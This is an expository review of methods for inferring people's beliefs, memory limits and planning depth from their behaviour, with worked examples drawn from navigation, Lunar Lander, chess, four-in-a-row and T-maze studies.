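Pointing with a mouse fits the LQG assumptions fairly well, because the user watches the cursor and corrects it continuously. *An Optimal Control Model of Mouse Pointing Using the LQR* (2020) found that even a model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs explains users' pointer movements well. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) concluded that modelling pointing well requires both noisy feedback and motor noise that grows with the movement, so an analyst should prefer Schultheis and colleagues' version of LQG to the ordinary one. Dragging a slider, panning a map and steering a vehicle in a game are similar tasks, and the effort cost would be no easier to interpret in them. *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances* combines energy, accuracy and time into a single cost because they are hard to tell apart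 by observing behaviour.

The quadratic cost is poorly suited to clicking buttons. It makes an error of 10 pixels a hundred times as bad as an error of 1 pixel, whereas a click anywhere inside a button works equally well and a click just outside it fails. The LQG model also has only continuous movements, so it can't represent the all-or-nothing decision to click.

The Gaussian assumption fits menu search even less well. Someone looking for "Print" may think it equally likely to be near the top or near the bottom. A Gaussian belief has a single peak, so it would make the middle the most probable location, where the user may already have looked. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues expect their nonlinear method to be inaccurate too when a belief has several peaks.

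The ordinary LQG model also cannot represent actions that users take to reduce their uncertainty, such as a typist glancing up to check for errors or a user moving their eyes to see a small icon clearly. Its Kalman filter's uncertainty depends on the noise and the target's drift, but not on what the user does. The nonlinear method can represent such actions when noise changes smoothly with position, as in the dark room. When the user chooses between separate things to look at, such as the keyboard and the text, the analyst still needs the slower methods based on simulated users.

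## Steering to a remembered target: inferring mistaken beliefs about the world

A user with sharp eyes and steady hands can still do badly if they are wrong about how a device responds. Someone who expects a hire car to have weak brakes will brake early, which is sensible given that belief. User J made this kind of mistake in the tracking task, thinking the target drifted half as far as it did.

Inverse rational control is a method for finding mistaken beliefs about the world. It assumes that people and animals do the best they can according to their own model of the world, and infers both that model and their rewards from what they do. Its developers call such behaviour rational but not optimal, because their model may be wrong.

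### Catching fireflies

Much of this work uses a navigation task in virtual reality. A target, the "firefly", flashes briefly on the ground, and the subject uses a joystick to steer to where it was. Small triangles on the ground appear and vanish too quickly to serve as landmarks, but they produce optic flow, the streaming of the scene past a moving observer. This flow shows roughly how fast the subject is going. The subject has to add up that speed over time to know when to stop.

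Suppose the joystick moves the subject at 2 metres per second, but the subject believes the speed is 1.6. If they rely on this belief alone, they will hold the joystick for 2.5 seconds to reach a target 4 metres away, and travel 5 metres. If the optic flow shows the true speed and they give it the same weight as their belief, they will estimate 1.8 metres per second and travel about 4.4 metres.

Subjects could also ignore the optic flow and memorise how long to hold the joystick for each distance. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* tested this in macaques and people, partly by changing how fast the joystick moved them. If subjects were adding up their speed over time, doubling it should halve their travel time for a given distance, whereas memorised times would stay the same. Both species relied heavily on the optic flow.

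### Forgetting the distance or expecting to be slow

People generally travel too far in this task, according to *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias* (2018). They might forget some of the distance they have covered and so think they still have further to go. Or they might expect to move slowly, which lowers their estimate of their speed whenever the optic flow is unclear.

A simple calculation shows how the predictions differ. Suppose one person's memory of the distance covered fades by 17% per second. Another expects speeds near zero, with a standard deviation twice that of the noise in what they see, so they perceive 80% of their true speed. Both travel 5 metres when aiming for a target 4 metres away.

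| Situation | Forgetting | Expecting slow speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Target at 4 m, speed 2 m/s | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Target at 8 m, speed 2 m/s | 14.6 m | 10.0 m |
| Target at 4 m, speed 4 m/s | 4.4 m | 5.0 m |
| Target at 4 m, speed 2 m/s, visual noise doubled | 5.0 m | 8.0 m |

Forgetting matters more on long journeys and less on fast ones. An expectation of slow speeds matters more when the optic flow is hard to read.

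In the 2018 experiment, an expectation of slow speeds explained people's errors better than forgetting did. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* cites evidence for the prediction in the last row, from experiments in which untrained people relied more on this expectation when the optic flow was sparser.

On journeys of around ten seconds or more, the bias reverses and people stop short. The 2018 model predicted this because it assumes that people maximise their expected reward, which can mean stopping before they think they have reached the target, since their uncertainty about their position grows as they travel. Suppose the target is 10 metres away and the subject has to stop within half a metre of it. If the standard deviation of their position estimate is 2 metres when they think they have gone 9 metres, and 2.5 metres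 when they think they have gone 10, their chance of success is 17% if they stop at 9 and 16% if they carry on to 10. An analyst who looked only at long journeys might conclude that people overestimate their speed.

### How inverse rational control works

To allow for beliefs, noise and rewards together, the analyst can treat the task as a POMDP in which the subject has their own parameters θ. These include how fast they think the joystick moves them, how noisy they think their view of the optic flow is, and how much they dislike effort. The true parameters of the task, φ, may be different, but the experimenter knows them. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, describe a version for continuous movement:

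1. Train one policy for all values of θ, as Moon, Do and colleagues later did for mouse pointing.
2. During training, keep track of what the simulated subject believes. An extended Kalman filter reduces the belief to a best guess of the position and its uncertainty, using straight-line approximations of the movement.
3. Choose a starting value of θ for the real subject. Draw 50 series of percepts, with the resulting beliefs, that could have accompanied the recorded journeys if this θ were right.
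4. Adjust θ in small steps to make those percepts and the recorded actions more probable.
5. Draw new percepts using the new θ, and repeat until it settles.

In step 4, the analyst maximises

Σ [ln O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)]

added up over time steps and over the 50 series. The first term is high when the percepts fit where the subject really was, and the second when the actions fit what the subject believed. The true movement of the world doesn't appear because it depends only on φ, which is already known.

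The subject travels 5 metres when the target is 4 metres away. A subject with correct beliefs would have stopped at about 4 metres, so under that θ it is very improbable that they would still be moving at 4.5 metres. If they perceive only 80% of their speed, they think they have gone 3.6 metres at that point, and the policy would have them continue.

The method returns only the single most probable θ, not a posterior like those in the mouse and tracking studies.

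### Tests on simulated animals

An earlier version, *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), handles tasks with separate steps. It divides beliefs into a limited number of levels and assumes the experimenter sees everything the subject sees. The test used a simulated animal and two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. Colours on the boxes give an unreliable hint about the food. The animal can walk between the boxes, rest in the middle, or press a button to open the box in front of it. Each press deducts 0.3 of a food reward.

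In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05. After the animal has emptied the box, the chance that it contains food again is 0.15 after one step, 0.27 after two and 0.37 after three. But the simulated animal believes the rates are 0.20 and 0.10, which would make these chances 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44. If it ignores the colours and thinks only about the next reward, it should press the button once the chance is above 0.3. It will therefore press after two steps, when the true chance is only 0.27, and lose food on average.

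An animal with correct beliefs would also press the button after two steps if its penalty for pressing were only 0.25. The analyst has to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different penalty, much as with user B's vision and impatience.

Wu and colleagues inferred the beliefs and costs together from 5,000 steps. The estimates were close to the true values, and their errors partly offset each other. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original did, but it also disliked pressing the button more. A simulated animal with the inferred values pressed, walked and waited about as often as the original. The researchers attribute the errors to the limited amount of data.

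Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, extended the method to brain activity, so that researchers could look for brain signals that track the inferred beliefs. They tested it on behaviour and brain activity from simulated agents.

Kwon and colleagues tested the continuous version on a simulated subject that made 500 firefly journeys of about 5 to 15 time steps each. The estimates closely matched the true parameters, though the simulated subject planned and updated its beliefs exactly as the method assumes. Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference admired the idea of training the policy only once, but considered the paper borderline because it lacked real data. One reviewer also wanted a comparison with the simpler model from the 2018 experiment.

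### Monkeys and people

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reports the method's first application to experimental data, which came from monkeys. The fitted model captured their steering and suggested that a monkey changes how much it relies on its senses when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, and that it values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. Instead of this difference in reward, a mistaken belief might produce similar behaviour, for instance if the monkey misjudges how far the joystick turns it. The conference abstract gives no figures on how well the method can separate these explanations. *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) has since applied the method to autism.

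Eye movements could provide an independent check on the inferred beliefs. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues found that people and monkeys keep looking towards the remembered target as they steer. Those who followed it better with their eyes also navigated better, and people steered less precisely when they had to keep their eyes still. If inverse rational control has correctly inferred where a subject believes the target is, that belief should predict where the subject looks.

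*Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* provides more detailed evidence of mistaken beliefs in people, using a simpler analysis. Fifteen people steered to remembered targets with a joystick whose response changed from trial to trial. It ranged from setting their speed, as in normal driving, to mostly setting their acceleration, which made steering sluggish, as on ice. Participants either saw optic flow, sat in the dark on a moving platform, or had both cues. Nobody told them how close they came to the target.

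Participants travelled further when the joystick was more sluggish, so they weren't fully allowing for the change. This effect was stronger in the dark, where the correlation between sluggishness and the error in distance was 0.52, compared with 0.36 with optic flow alone.

The researchers modelled each person's estimate of the joystick's sluggishness as a compromise between what the person expected and what they sensed on that trial. The fits imply that, on average, people gave the evidence about half the weight with optic flow but only about 8% in the dark. If the joystick was twice as sluggish as expected, a person with these weights would judge it 1.4 times as sluggish as expected with optic flow and 1.06 times in the dark.

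The researchers then replayed each person's joystick movements with the estimated sluggishness to work out where the person thought they had stopped. These believed stopping points no longer depended on how sluggish the joystick was. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted the estimates to make the errors in these stopping points small. The comparison with other models is more convincing. A model in which people assumed the same sluggishness on every trial did about as well in the dark, but substantially worse with optic flow. So people noticed the changes when they had optic flow, and partly corrected for them.

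The analysis took the joystick movements as given, without testing whether they were the best ones for someone with those beliefs. That made it much easier than inverse rational control, but it can't predict how the same person would steer with a different joystick.

### Landing a spacecraft that seems slower than it is

If software can infer how a user mistakenly expects a device to respond, it can make the device respond that way. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most players crash often.

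The method searches for a version of the game's physics in which the player's actions would have been nearly optimal. It makes the usual assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely, but judges each action by what the player believes the action will do. The researchers had to specify the rewards, such as a bonus for landing and a penalty for crashing. In principle the method can work without known rewards, but they found that the player's beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

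The experiment also used nine landing sites, so the program had to find one set of beliefs that explained journeys to all of them. With only one site, it could have explained any action by attributing to the player the belief that the action leads straight to the flags.

The program used 100 random versions of the physics, which differed in seven settings such as engine power. Game speed mattered most, and the players' actions made more sense in a game slower than the real one. To assist a player, the program estimated where the player expected each action to take the craft, then took the action that would bring it closest to that position and motion in the real game.

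Each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. Assistance increased successful landings and reduced crashes (p < 0.0001 for both). The table gives some of the other results, with ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
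| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The assistance clearly worked, although players still crashed fairly often. It is less clear that it worked because the program had correctly inferred their beliefs. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also help a player with slow reactions, so the program might have mistaken a limit on reaction time for a belief about physics. Comparing the assistance with a version that only slowed the craft down would have been a good way to test this.

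The study also provides little evidence about differences between people. The program learned from earlier participants' unassisted rounds, because some participants played with assistance first. Reddy and colleagues later checked that each person's own data led to the same model. The players may therefore have shared a mistake, as people do when they underestimate inertia, but the program didn't tailor its help to individual players.

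Simulated users provide firmer evidence that the method can find a mistaken belief, because their beliefs are known. One simulated user steered a point towards a target as though the point had no inertia, and the point kept overshooting the target or flying out of bounds. From 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets, the method correctly inferred that this user believed the keys controlled speed instead of acceleration.

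Another test scrambled the user's controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that users know what the buttons do, so it inferred the wrong rewards. It inferred accurate rewards when given the user's beliefs about the controls, which the method had learned separately on tasks with known rewards. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than guessing but much worse than learning them separately, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

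### Beliefs that users unlearn

A wrong belief about a joystick affects behaviour much as a constraint such as noisy vision does, but the constraint persists, whereas the user may correct the belief after a few bad landings. Reddy and colleagues assume that the belief stays the same. They argue that this is reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls unintuitive, though it probably isn't reasonable for a beginner.

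Suppose a user starts out believing that a joystick is 60% as fast as it really is, and each attempt removes a tenth of the remaining error. The average belief over 30 attempts is 87% of the true speed, and a method that assumes a fixed belief will return an estimate close to that. This estimate matches the user's belief at about the twelfth attempt. By the thirtieth, the user believes the joystick is 98% as fast as it really is, so software that relied on the estimate would correct for a much larger error than the user still had.

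Assistance can also prolong a player's mistaken belief. If the software makes the craft behave as the player expects, the player has no reason to learn how it really behaves, and may crash again when the assistance is off. This might be acceptable for someone who always flies with assistance, but not for a trainee pilot.

The expectation of slow speeds is harder to classify. It isn't specific to one joystick and may come from long experience outside the laboratory, so it could last through an experiment much as a constraint would. But beliefs about a particular device can clearly come from training. When the researchers reduced the density of optic flow 50-fold in the macaque experiment, the animals had to rely substantially on what they had learned about how the joystick moved them.

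It can be hard to tell from the data whether a belief is changing. In the experiment with the sluggish joystick, a model with fixed expectations explained people's errors about as well as one in which expectations changed after every trial. The participants got no feedback about their errors, and the researchers left open whether feedback would remove the bias. An experimenter could find out by adding feedback halfway through and fitting the model to each half separately. A mistaken belief should move towards the truth in the second half, while visual noise should stay about the same.

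If the belief does change, the analyst can model the learning and infer both the user's initial belief and how quickly they revise it. The speed of learning is more likely to be a lasting constraint than the belief itself. With both estimates, software could predict when the user will no longer need help.

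## Chess and mazes: inferring how far someone thinks ahead

A chess player can see the whole board and knows how every piece moves, but can't work through all the consequences of a move before making it. The constraint here is how much the player can compute. An analyst who could estimate that limit from someone's moves would know which problems that person can solve alone and which require a hint.

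### Why random mistakes differ from limited thinking

Most models of imperfect choice use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(τQ), where Q is the action's true value and a higher τ means fewer mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used this rule for their simulated user. If one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other and τ is 1, the person picks it 88% of the time. For a given τ, this probability depends only on the difference in value, however hard the values are to work out.

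Suppose someone stands in a maze between two passages. The left one leads to a 6-point exit in 2 steps, and the right one leads to a 12-point exit in 6 steps. Each step loses the person a point, so going left earns 4 points and going right earns 6. In an easy maze, neither passage branches, so the person can find both exits by checking 8 squares. In a hard maze, the right passage forks after every step. The better exit is still 6 steps away, but a person who checks the nearest squares first may have to check 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 squares on that side to find it.

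Someone who can check 20 squares before setting off will go right in the easy maze and left in the hard one, where they reach that limit before finding the better exit. With τ = 1, the Boltzmann model gives an 88% chance of going right in both. If the person tries each maze ten times and the analyst fits τ to all 20 choices, the best fit is τ = 0, which describes someone choosing at random, even though this person's choices are completely predictable.

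In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) use a similar example to argue for modelling the search itself. An analyst who knows how far a person searches can see that the person would prefer the better exit and only needs a hint to go right. In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob suggests that an assistant could step in when it can tell a person is about to make a mistake.

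### One run for every budget

The latent inference budget model assumes that the person runs a planning algorithm and stops it after k steps. This budget k is latent, meaning that the analyst can't see it, so the likelihood adds up all the possibilities:

p(a | s) = Σ p(k) × πₖ(a | s), summed over all budgets k

Here πₖ gives the choices of a planner that stops after k steps, and p(k) is the probability that the person has a budget of k steps for a given move.

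Suppose the planner goes left 90% of the time after one or two steps of planning, and right 90% of the time after three or four. If the four budgets are equally likely, the probability of going right is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.5. When the person goes right, the probability that they planned for at least three steps rises from 50% to 90%. With many moves, the analyst can find the p(k) that makes those moves most probable and estimate unknown rewards at the same time.

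Computing the sum requires the planner's choice at every budget. Jacob and colleagues get all of these choices from a single run by using anytime algorithms, which build each step on the one before and have a usable answer whenever they stop. To cover budgets from 1 to 100, the program runs the planner once for 100 steps and records its preferences after each step. Separate runs would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. In the menu model, by contrast, trying one new fixation duration required hours of retraining.

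### Mazes, colours and chess

The maze test used simulated travellers with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes with five exits of unknown value. The budget model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model showed no significant differences between the travellers. This shows only that the calculation works when travellers plan with exactly the algorithm that the analysis assumes.

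The other two tests used human data. One used 46,994 rounds of a game that Will Monroe and colleagues studied in 2017. In each round, a speaker and a listener see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. A speaker with a budget of zero uses whatever word fits the colour. A speaker with a budget of one also considers how a listener would interpret the word. Suppose the target is a bluish purple next to another purple. If "purple" would lead a literal-minded listener to the target half the time and "blue" 80% of the time, a speaker with a budget of one says "blue" with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62%.

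For chess, the planner was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play one position at a time. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, using about 6 million moves from the website Lichess. They estimated budgets from 50,000 other moves and tested the predictions on about 12,000 more.

The table shows how often each method predicted the next step, the colour the speaker meant, or the next chess move. The alternative method in the third column also adapts to each group of players, but it varies how random the choices are or, in chess, how much the player trusts a first impression over the results of the search.

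| Test | No search | Fixed search | Rival method | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 5% | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, grouped by skill | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 42.1% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The maze figures are oddly low, since guessing one of four directions would be right a quarter of the time, so the measure may be stricter than described. The gains for people are tiny. With 12,000 test moves, each chess figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, although comparing the methods on the same moves is more precise. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the colour games by difficulty instead of skill, the budget model did worse than the one with no search, at 82.7%.

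The case for the method therefore rests on whether the budgets have something to do with thinking. In chess, there are two independent signs that they do: budgets rose with the player's rating, which reflects results in many other games, and with the time allowed, from games of under half a minute to games of 25 minutes or more. But players choose the length of their games, and the analysis compared budgets with the format, not the time players spent on each move. Budgets also rose with the opponent's rating, though this may just repeat the result for the player's own rating, because chess websites tend to pair people of similar strength.

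In the colour game, the model inferred that speakers reasoned about the listener only when the three colours were hardest to tell apart. It also inferred that speakers in the least successful pairs were purely literal, but this is weaker evidence because words that single out the target both help a pair succeed and lead the model to infer a higher budget.

### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

This analysis assumes that all the chess players evaluate positions in the same way, so if strong players judge positions better, the model may have to attribute their moves to more search. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates a separate evaluation for each player, together with the search.

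In the game, a larger version of noughts and crosses, two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The modelled player judges a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and weighting each type, but overlooks some patterns. They repeatedly extend the line of play that looks best and drop moves that look much worse than the alternatives, until the search stops at random. Planning depth is the length of the best line when the search stops, counting each player's moves separately.

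The likelihood of a move has no formula, because it depends on which patterns the player overlooked and when they stopped. Counting matches in a fixed number of simulations, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski did with journeys, works badly for rare moves. A move with a probability of 1% would be missing from 50 simulations 61% of the time, and the model would then appear to rule out something the player actually did. Van Opheusden and colleagues used inverse binomial sampling, which keeps simulating until the model makes the player's move. If that takes K attempts, the estimate of the log-likelihood is

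−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if the first attempt matches. A match on the fourth attempt gives −1.83. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many repetitions is exactly the logarithm of the true probability. Fitting one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores. That was too slow for a full parameter-recovery test, so the researchers checked that repeated fits to the same person agreed.

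Thirty people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth started at a little over 5 moves and rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings improved by 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and better attention for 46. Their evaluation of positions did not improve. They played slightly faster in later sessions, so the extra depth did not come from taking longer. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth rose by about one move per 100 games, and evaluation also improved.

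Another experiment is a stronger test than the chess ratings because it assigned time limits at random. Thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater with 20 seconds than with 5 (p = 0.019). Their play didn't improve, though, which is surprising if they were planning further ahead. Under the model, the explanation is that they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time.

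The model, fitted only to people's moves, also predicted how long they took over each one, with an average correlation of 0.35. Among ten people whose eye movements were tracked, the squares the model searched correlated with the squares they looked at (0.54). These results are evidence that the search reflects how people think and is more than a convenient way to describe their moves.

The estimated depth is less certain than the finding that depth increases with expertise. Players say they plan fewer moves ahead than the model's estimate of four to six. The modelled player often keeps searching after the decision is settled, whereas people tend to stop. Adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimates, but the players' moves don't determine how strict that rule should be. Depth still rose with expertise under every version of the rule that van Opheusden and colleagues tried.

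### A price instead of a budget

A model can also subtract a small penalty in points for each square a person considers, instead of capping their thinking with a fixed budget. The person then thinks more when more is at stake. If the better exit in the hard maze were worth 1,000 points, someone with a fixed budget of 20 squares would still miss it, while someone with a small penalty per square would keep looking.

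Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, put the price on information. They assume that a person maximises

expected reward − α × I(decisions) − β × I(model) − η × I(beliefs)

Each I measures how far the person departs from a default. The first measures departures from habitual actions, such as the standard clinical guidelines. The second measures departures from a neutral view of how the world works. A low positive β means that the person faces little penalty for believing what suits them, which Jarrett and colleagues call optimism. The last measures surprising changes of belief, so someone with a high η adapts less readily to new evidence.

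If only α matters and the default is to choose at random, the best policy is the Boltzmann model with τ = 1/α, except that Q now includes the penalty for later decisions. This partly fixes the model's problem with mazes. Picking the right branch at all five forks takes five bits of information, so the hard maze is now less attractive than the easy one. However, a sixth fork would add only one more bit but double the number of squares to search, so a penalty on information still understates how quickly a search gets harder.

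Inverse decision modelling fixes some of these quantities as a standard and infers the rest from behaviour. For instance, an analyst might fix the reward and then ask how a doctor departs from that standard. Fixing the reward avoids the ambiguity between planners and rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

In a simulated example, a doctor must decide whether a patient is ill. Each test is right 70% of the time and deducts 1 point. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. After two positive tests, the probability of illness is 84%, and after three it is 93%. A neutral doctor waits for the third. An optimistic doctor stops after two because they overrate the tests, and so does a doctor who adapts poorly and settles for less evidence.

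Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't distinguish these two doctors. It makes both appear to mind errors less than they should. It estimates the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a correct one for one doctor and 2.6 times for the other, when the true figure is 3.6. The method of Jarrett and colleagues distinguished them using data from 1,000 simulated patients.

They then applied it to the records of 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which doctors decided whether to order a brain scan. They estimated β at 3.86 for all patients together, but 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for people over 75. They conclude that doctors were less optimistic about these groups, which fits the known risks. However, the differences between the three groups mean little. Optimism is 1/β, which is 0.26 for all patients and below 0.002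 in each of these groups, so by all three estimates the doctors were essentially neutral.

No one measured the doctors' optimism separately, and the researchers set the reward for reaching a confident diagnosis themselves. If certainty matters more to doctors when a patient is over 75, that could wrongly appear in the estimates as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues present their estimates as an "as-if" description of behaviour, not a claim about how doctors actually think.

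### Deep search or good judgement

Van Opheusden and colleagues make the stronger claim that people plan with an algorithm similar to their model's. The main objection is that any estimate of depth depends on the algorithm the analyst assumes. In four-in-a-row, three pieces in a row with both ends open nearly always win, because the opponent can block only one end. A beginner who recognises only a completed row of four has to look three moves ahead to see this: their own move, the block, and the winning move. An experienced player who knows the pattern can choose the same move by looking only one move ahead.

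In any search, no set of moves can reveal the depth if the analyst allows every possible evaluation. The values that a three-move search gives to the available moves could also come from a one-move search whose evaluation already contains the results of the other two moves. *Depth or Description?* (2026), a study of artificial planners, reports an extreme case in which a rule that scores only the next step makes the best possible decisions about which information to collect. A tree search with limited computing falls well short on the same task.

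The estimates in four-in-a-row depend on players using a few simple patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues concede that they can't rule out others. But they argue that changes in the weights of the patterns they included don't look like changes in depth, and that stronger players planned deeper in all 22 versions of the model that allowed the comparison. They also suggest that skill at recognising patterns and skill at planning ahead are related. Experienced players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, especially the patterns that matter in the game, and someone who recognises patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time.

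Later work makes the absolute numbers more doubtful. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games, once each. A model that looks one move ahead predicted their 9,892 moves much better than one that looks about five ahead, giving the typical move 1.7 times the probability. Practice may explain part of the difference from the earlier study, which found a depth of about 5 and whose players had half an hour with the game in their first session. But four more sessions increased the estimated depth by only about one move, so the choice of model probably matters too. Collins and colleagues' two models also differ in how they evaluate positions, so the comparison doesn't test depth alone.

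Planning may be limited by something other than depth. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (2026) compares models in which people ignore everything beyond a certain depth, everything below a certain value, or all but the few best options. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025) estimates depth separately under each of four assumed strategies, which at least shows how much the estimate depends on the strategy. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) claims only that people adjust their depth to the problem, whatever algorithm they use.

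Watching people plan answers the objection more directly. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues designed a task that records each step of a person's planning, which can separate models that predict the same final choice. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) used mouse tracking and found that people adapt their planning to the problem in a way that no single simple strategy explains. Those simple strategies include best-first search, which the four-in-a-row model uses. A player who changes strategy could therefore appear to change how far ahead they think.

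Even a complete record of what someone considered may not show what decided the move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row and extracted the moves they considered from their written reasoning. The models often wrote out several moves of lookahead, but an evaluation of the position after the first move predicted their choices better than the full search did. The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about the move's immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of cases, and restoring the deeper lookahead made almost no further difference. In contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues found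 that cognitive models with a deeper search predicted people's moves better.

Changing the rules could help separate search from judgement. In some of the games studied by Collins and colleagues, the player who completes a row loses. If experienced four-in-a-row players switched to such a game, the patterns they had learned would mislead them, but any general ability to search further would still help. An analyst could refit the pattern weights and see whether these players still appeared to plan further ahead than beginners.

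## A forgetful user: inferring memory loss during the task

Fitting the four-in-a-row model took about an hour per person, which is fine for a researcher who already has all the moves. But an assistant that helps during a task has to work from the user's first few actions and update its estimate after each new one. Zhu and colleagues developed a method for doing this when the user's limit is memory. Their simulated user knows exactly how the world works but forgets what they have seen, unlike the subjects in the firefly studies, who could be wrong about how a joystick works.

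### Forgetting on the way to the turn

The user starts in a corridor of a small T-shaped maze and can see only the squares right next to them. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and each of the two arms at the top ends in an object. The user has to go to the arm whose object matches the one in the room. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for reaching the correct arm and zero for the wrong one.

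Each time the user sees the object in the room, they store a memory of it. At every step, each of these memories vanishes with probability θ. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of 11 values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The learned behaviour changes with θ:

- At θ = 0, the user steps down once to see the object and then goes straight to the correct arm.
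- At θ = 0.4, the user looks at the object several times before leaving.
- At θ = 0.7, the user sets off, forgets the object on the way, and goes back to look again.
- At θ = 1, the user never visits the room and picks an arm at random.

Looking several times helps because the memories vanish independently. If θ is 0.4 and the latest memory has to last three steps, it survives 22% of the time. Two earlier looks add memories that have to last four and five steps, which raises the chance that at least one survives to 37%. A user who remembers nothing still guesses right half the time, so the extra looks raise the chance of choosing the correct arm from 61% to 69%. If the limit is 100 steps, the two extra steps reduce the reward for a correct choice by only 0.018.

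At θ = 0.7, the user forgets what they saw within two steps 91% of the time. They are still close to the room at that point, so going back takes few steps. At θ = 1, visiting the room would waste time.

An analyst who assumed perfect memory could mistake the extra looks for a liking for the room, as in the dark-room example.

### Why one lost memory changes the whole belief

Users in the earlier models update their beliefs one step at a time and can discard old observations, because their beliefs already contain everything useful from those observations.

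A one-step update doesn't work for a user who forgets. Suppose the user sees a ball at step 2 and becomes certain that the ball arm is correct. At step 6, the memory vanishes. The belief from step 5 still gives the ball arm a probability of 1, and nothing the user sees in the corridor would lower it. The update would therefore leave the user certain of something they no longer remember.

Zhu and colleagues instead recompute the belief from the start at every step, using only what is left in memory:

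b̃ₜ(sₜ) ∝ Σ p(s₀) O(õ₀ | s₀) × Π O(õᵢ | sᵢ) T(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, ãᵢ₋₁)

Here õᵢ and ãᵢ are the observation and action from step i as the user now remembers them. The product runs over all steps up to t, and the sum over all earlier states. Once the user forgets the ball, the probability of each arm returns to 1/2.

In this formula, the user treats whatever they remember as accurate and doesn't consider that they may have forgotten something. The policy does account for forgetting, because it was learned through practice with the same θ, where looking twice was worthwhile.

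### Tracking the memory and the rate of forgetting together

The analyst sees the maze and the user's actions but not the user's memory. To estimate θ, they have to consider every memory the user might have at each step. Zhu and colleagues approximate this with a nested particle filter. A particle is one guess about something hidden, with a weight that says how plausible it is. The outer particles are guesses about θ, and each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about what the user currently remembers. After each action, the program does the following:

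1. Apply one step of forgetting to every guessed memory, at the rate its θ implies, and add the latest observation.
2. Compute the belief that a user with that memory would have.
3. Look up how likely the observed action is for a user with that belief and that θ.
4. Multiply the weight of the guessed memory by this probability.
5. Multiply the weight of each θ by the average probability across its guessed memories, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.

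Suppose θ is either 0.2 or 0.7, with equal probability, and the program keeps 100 guessed memories for each. The user looks at the object, takes two steps towards the turn, and then goes back. After the two steps, about 64 of the 100 memories under θ = 0.2 still contain the object, compared with 9 under θ = 0.7. If users go back 90% of the time when they have forgotten and 5% of the time when they haven't, the probability of going back is 36% under θ = 0.2 and 82% under θ = 0.7. Seeing the user go back therefore raises the probability of θ = 0.7 from 50% to 70%.

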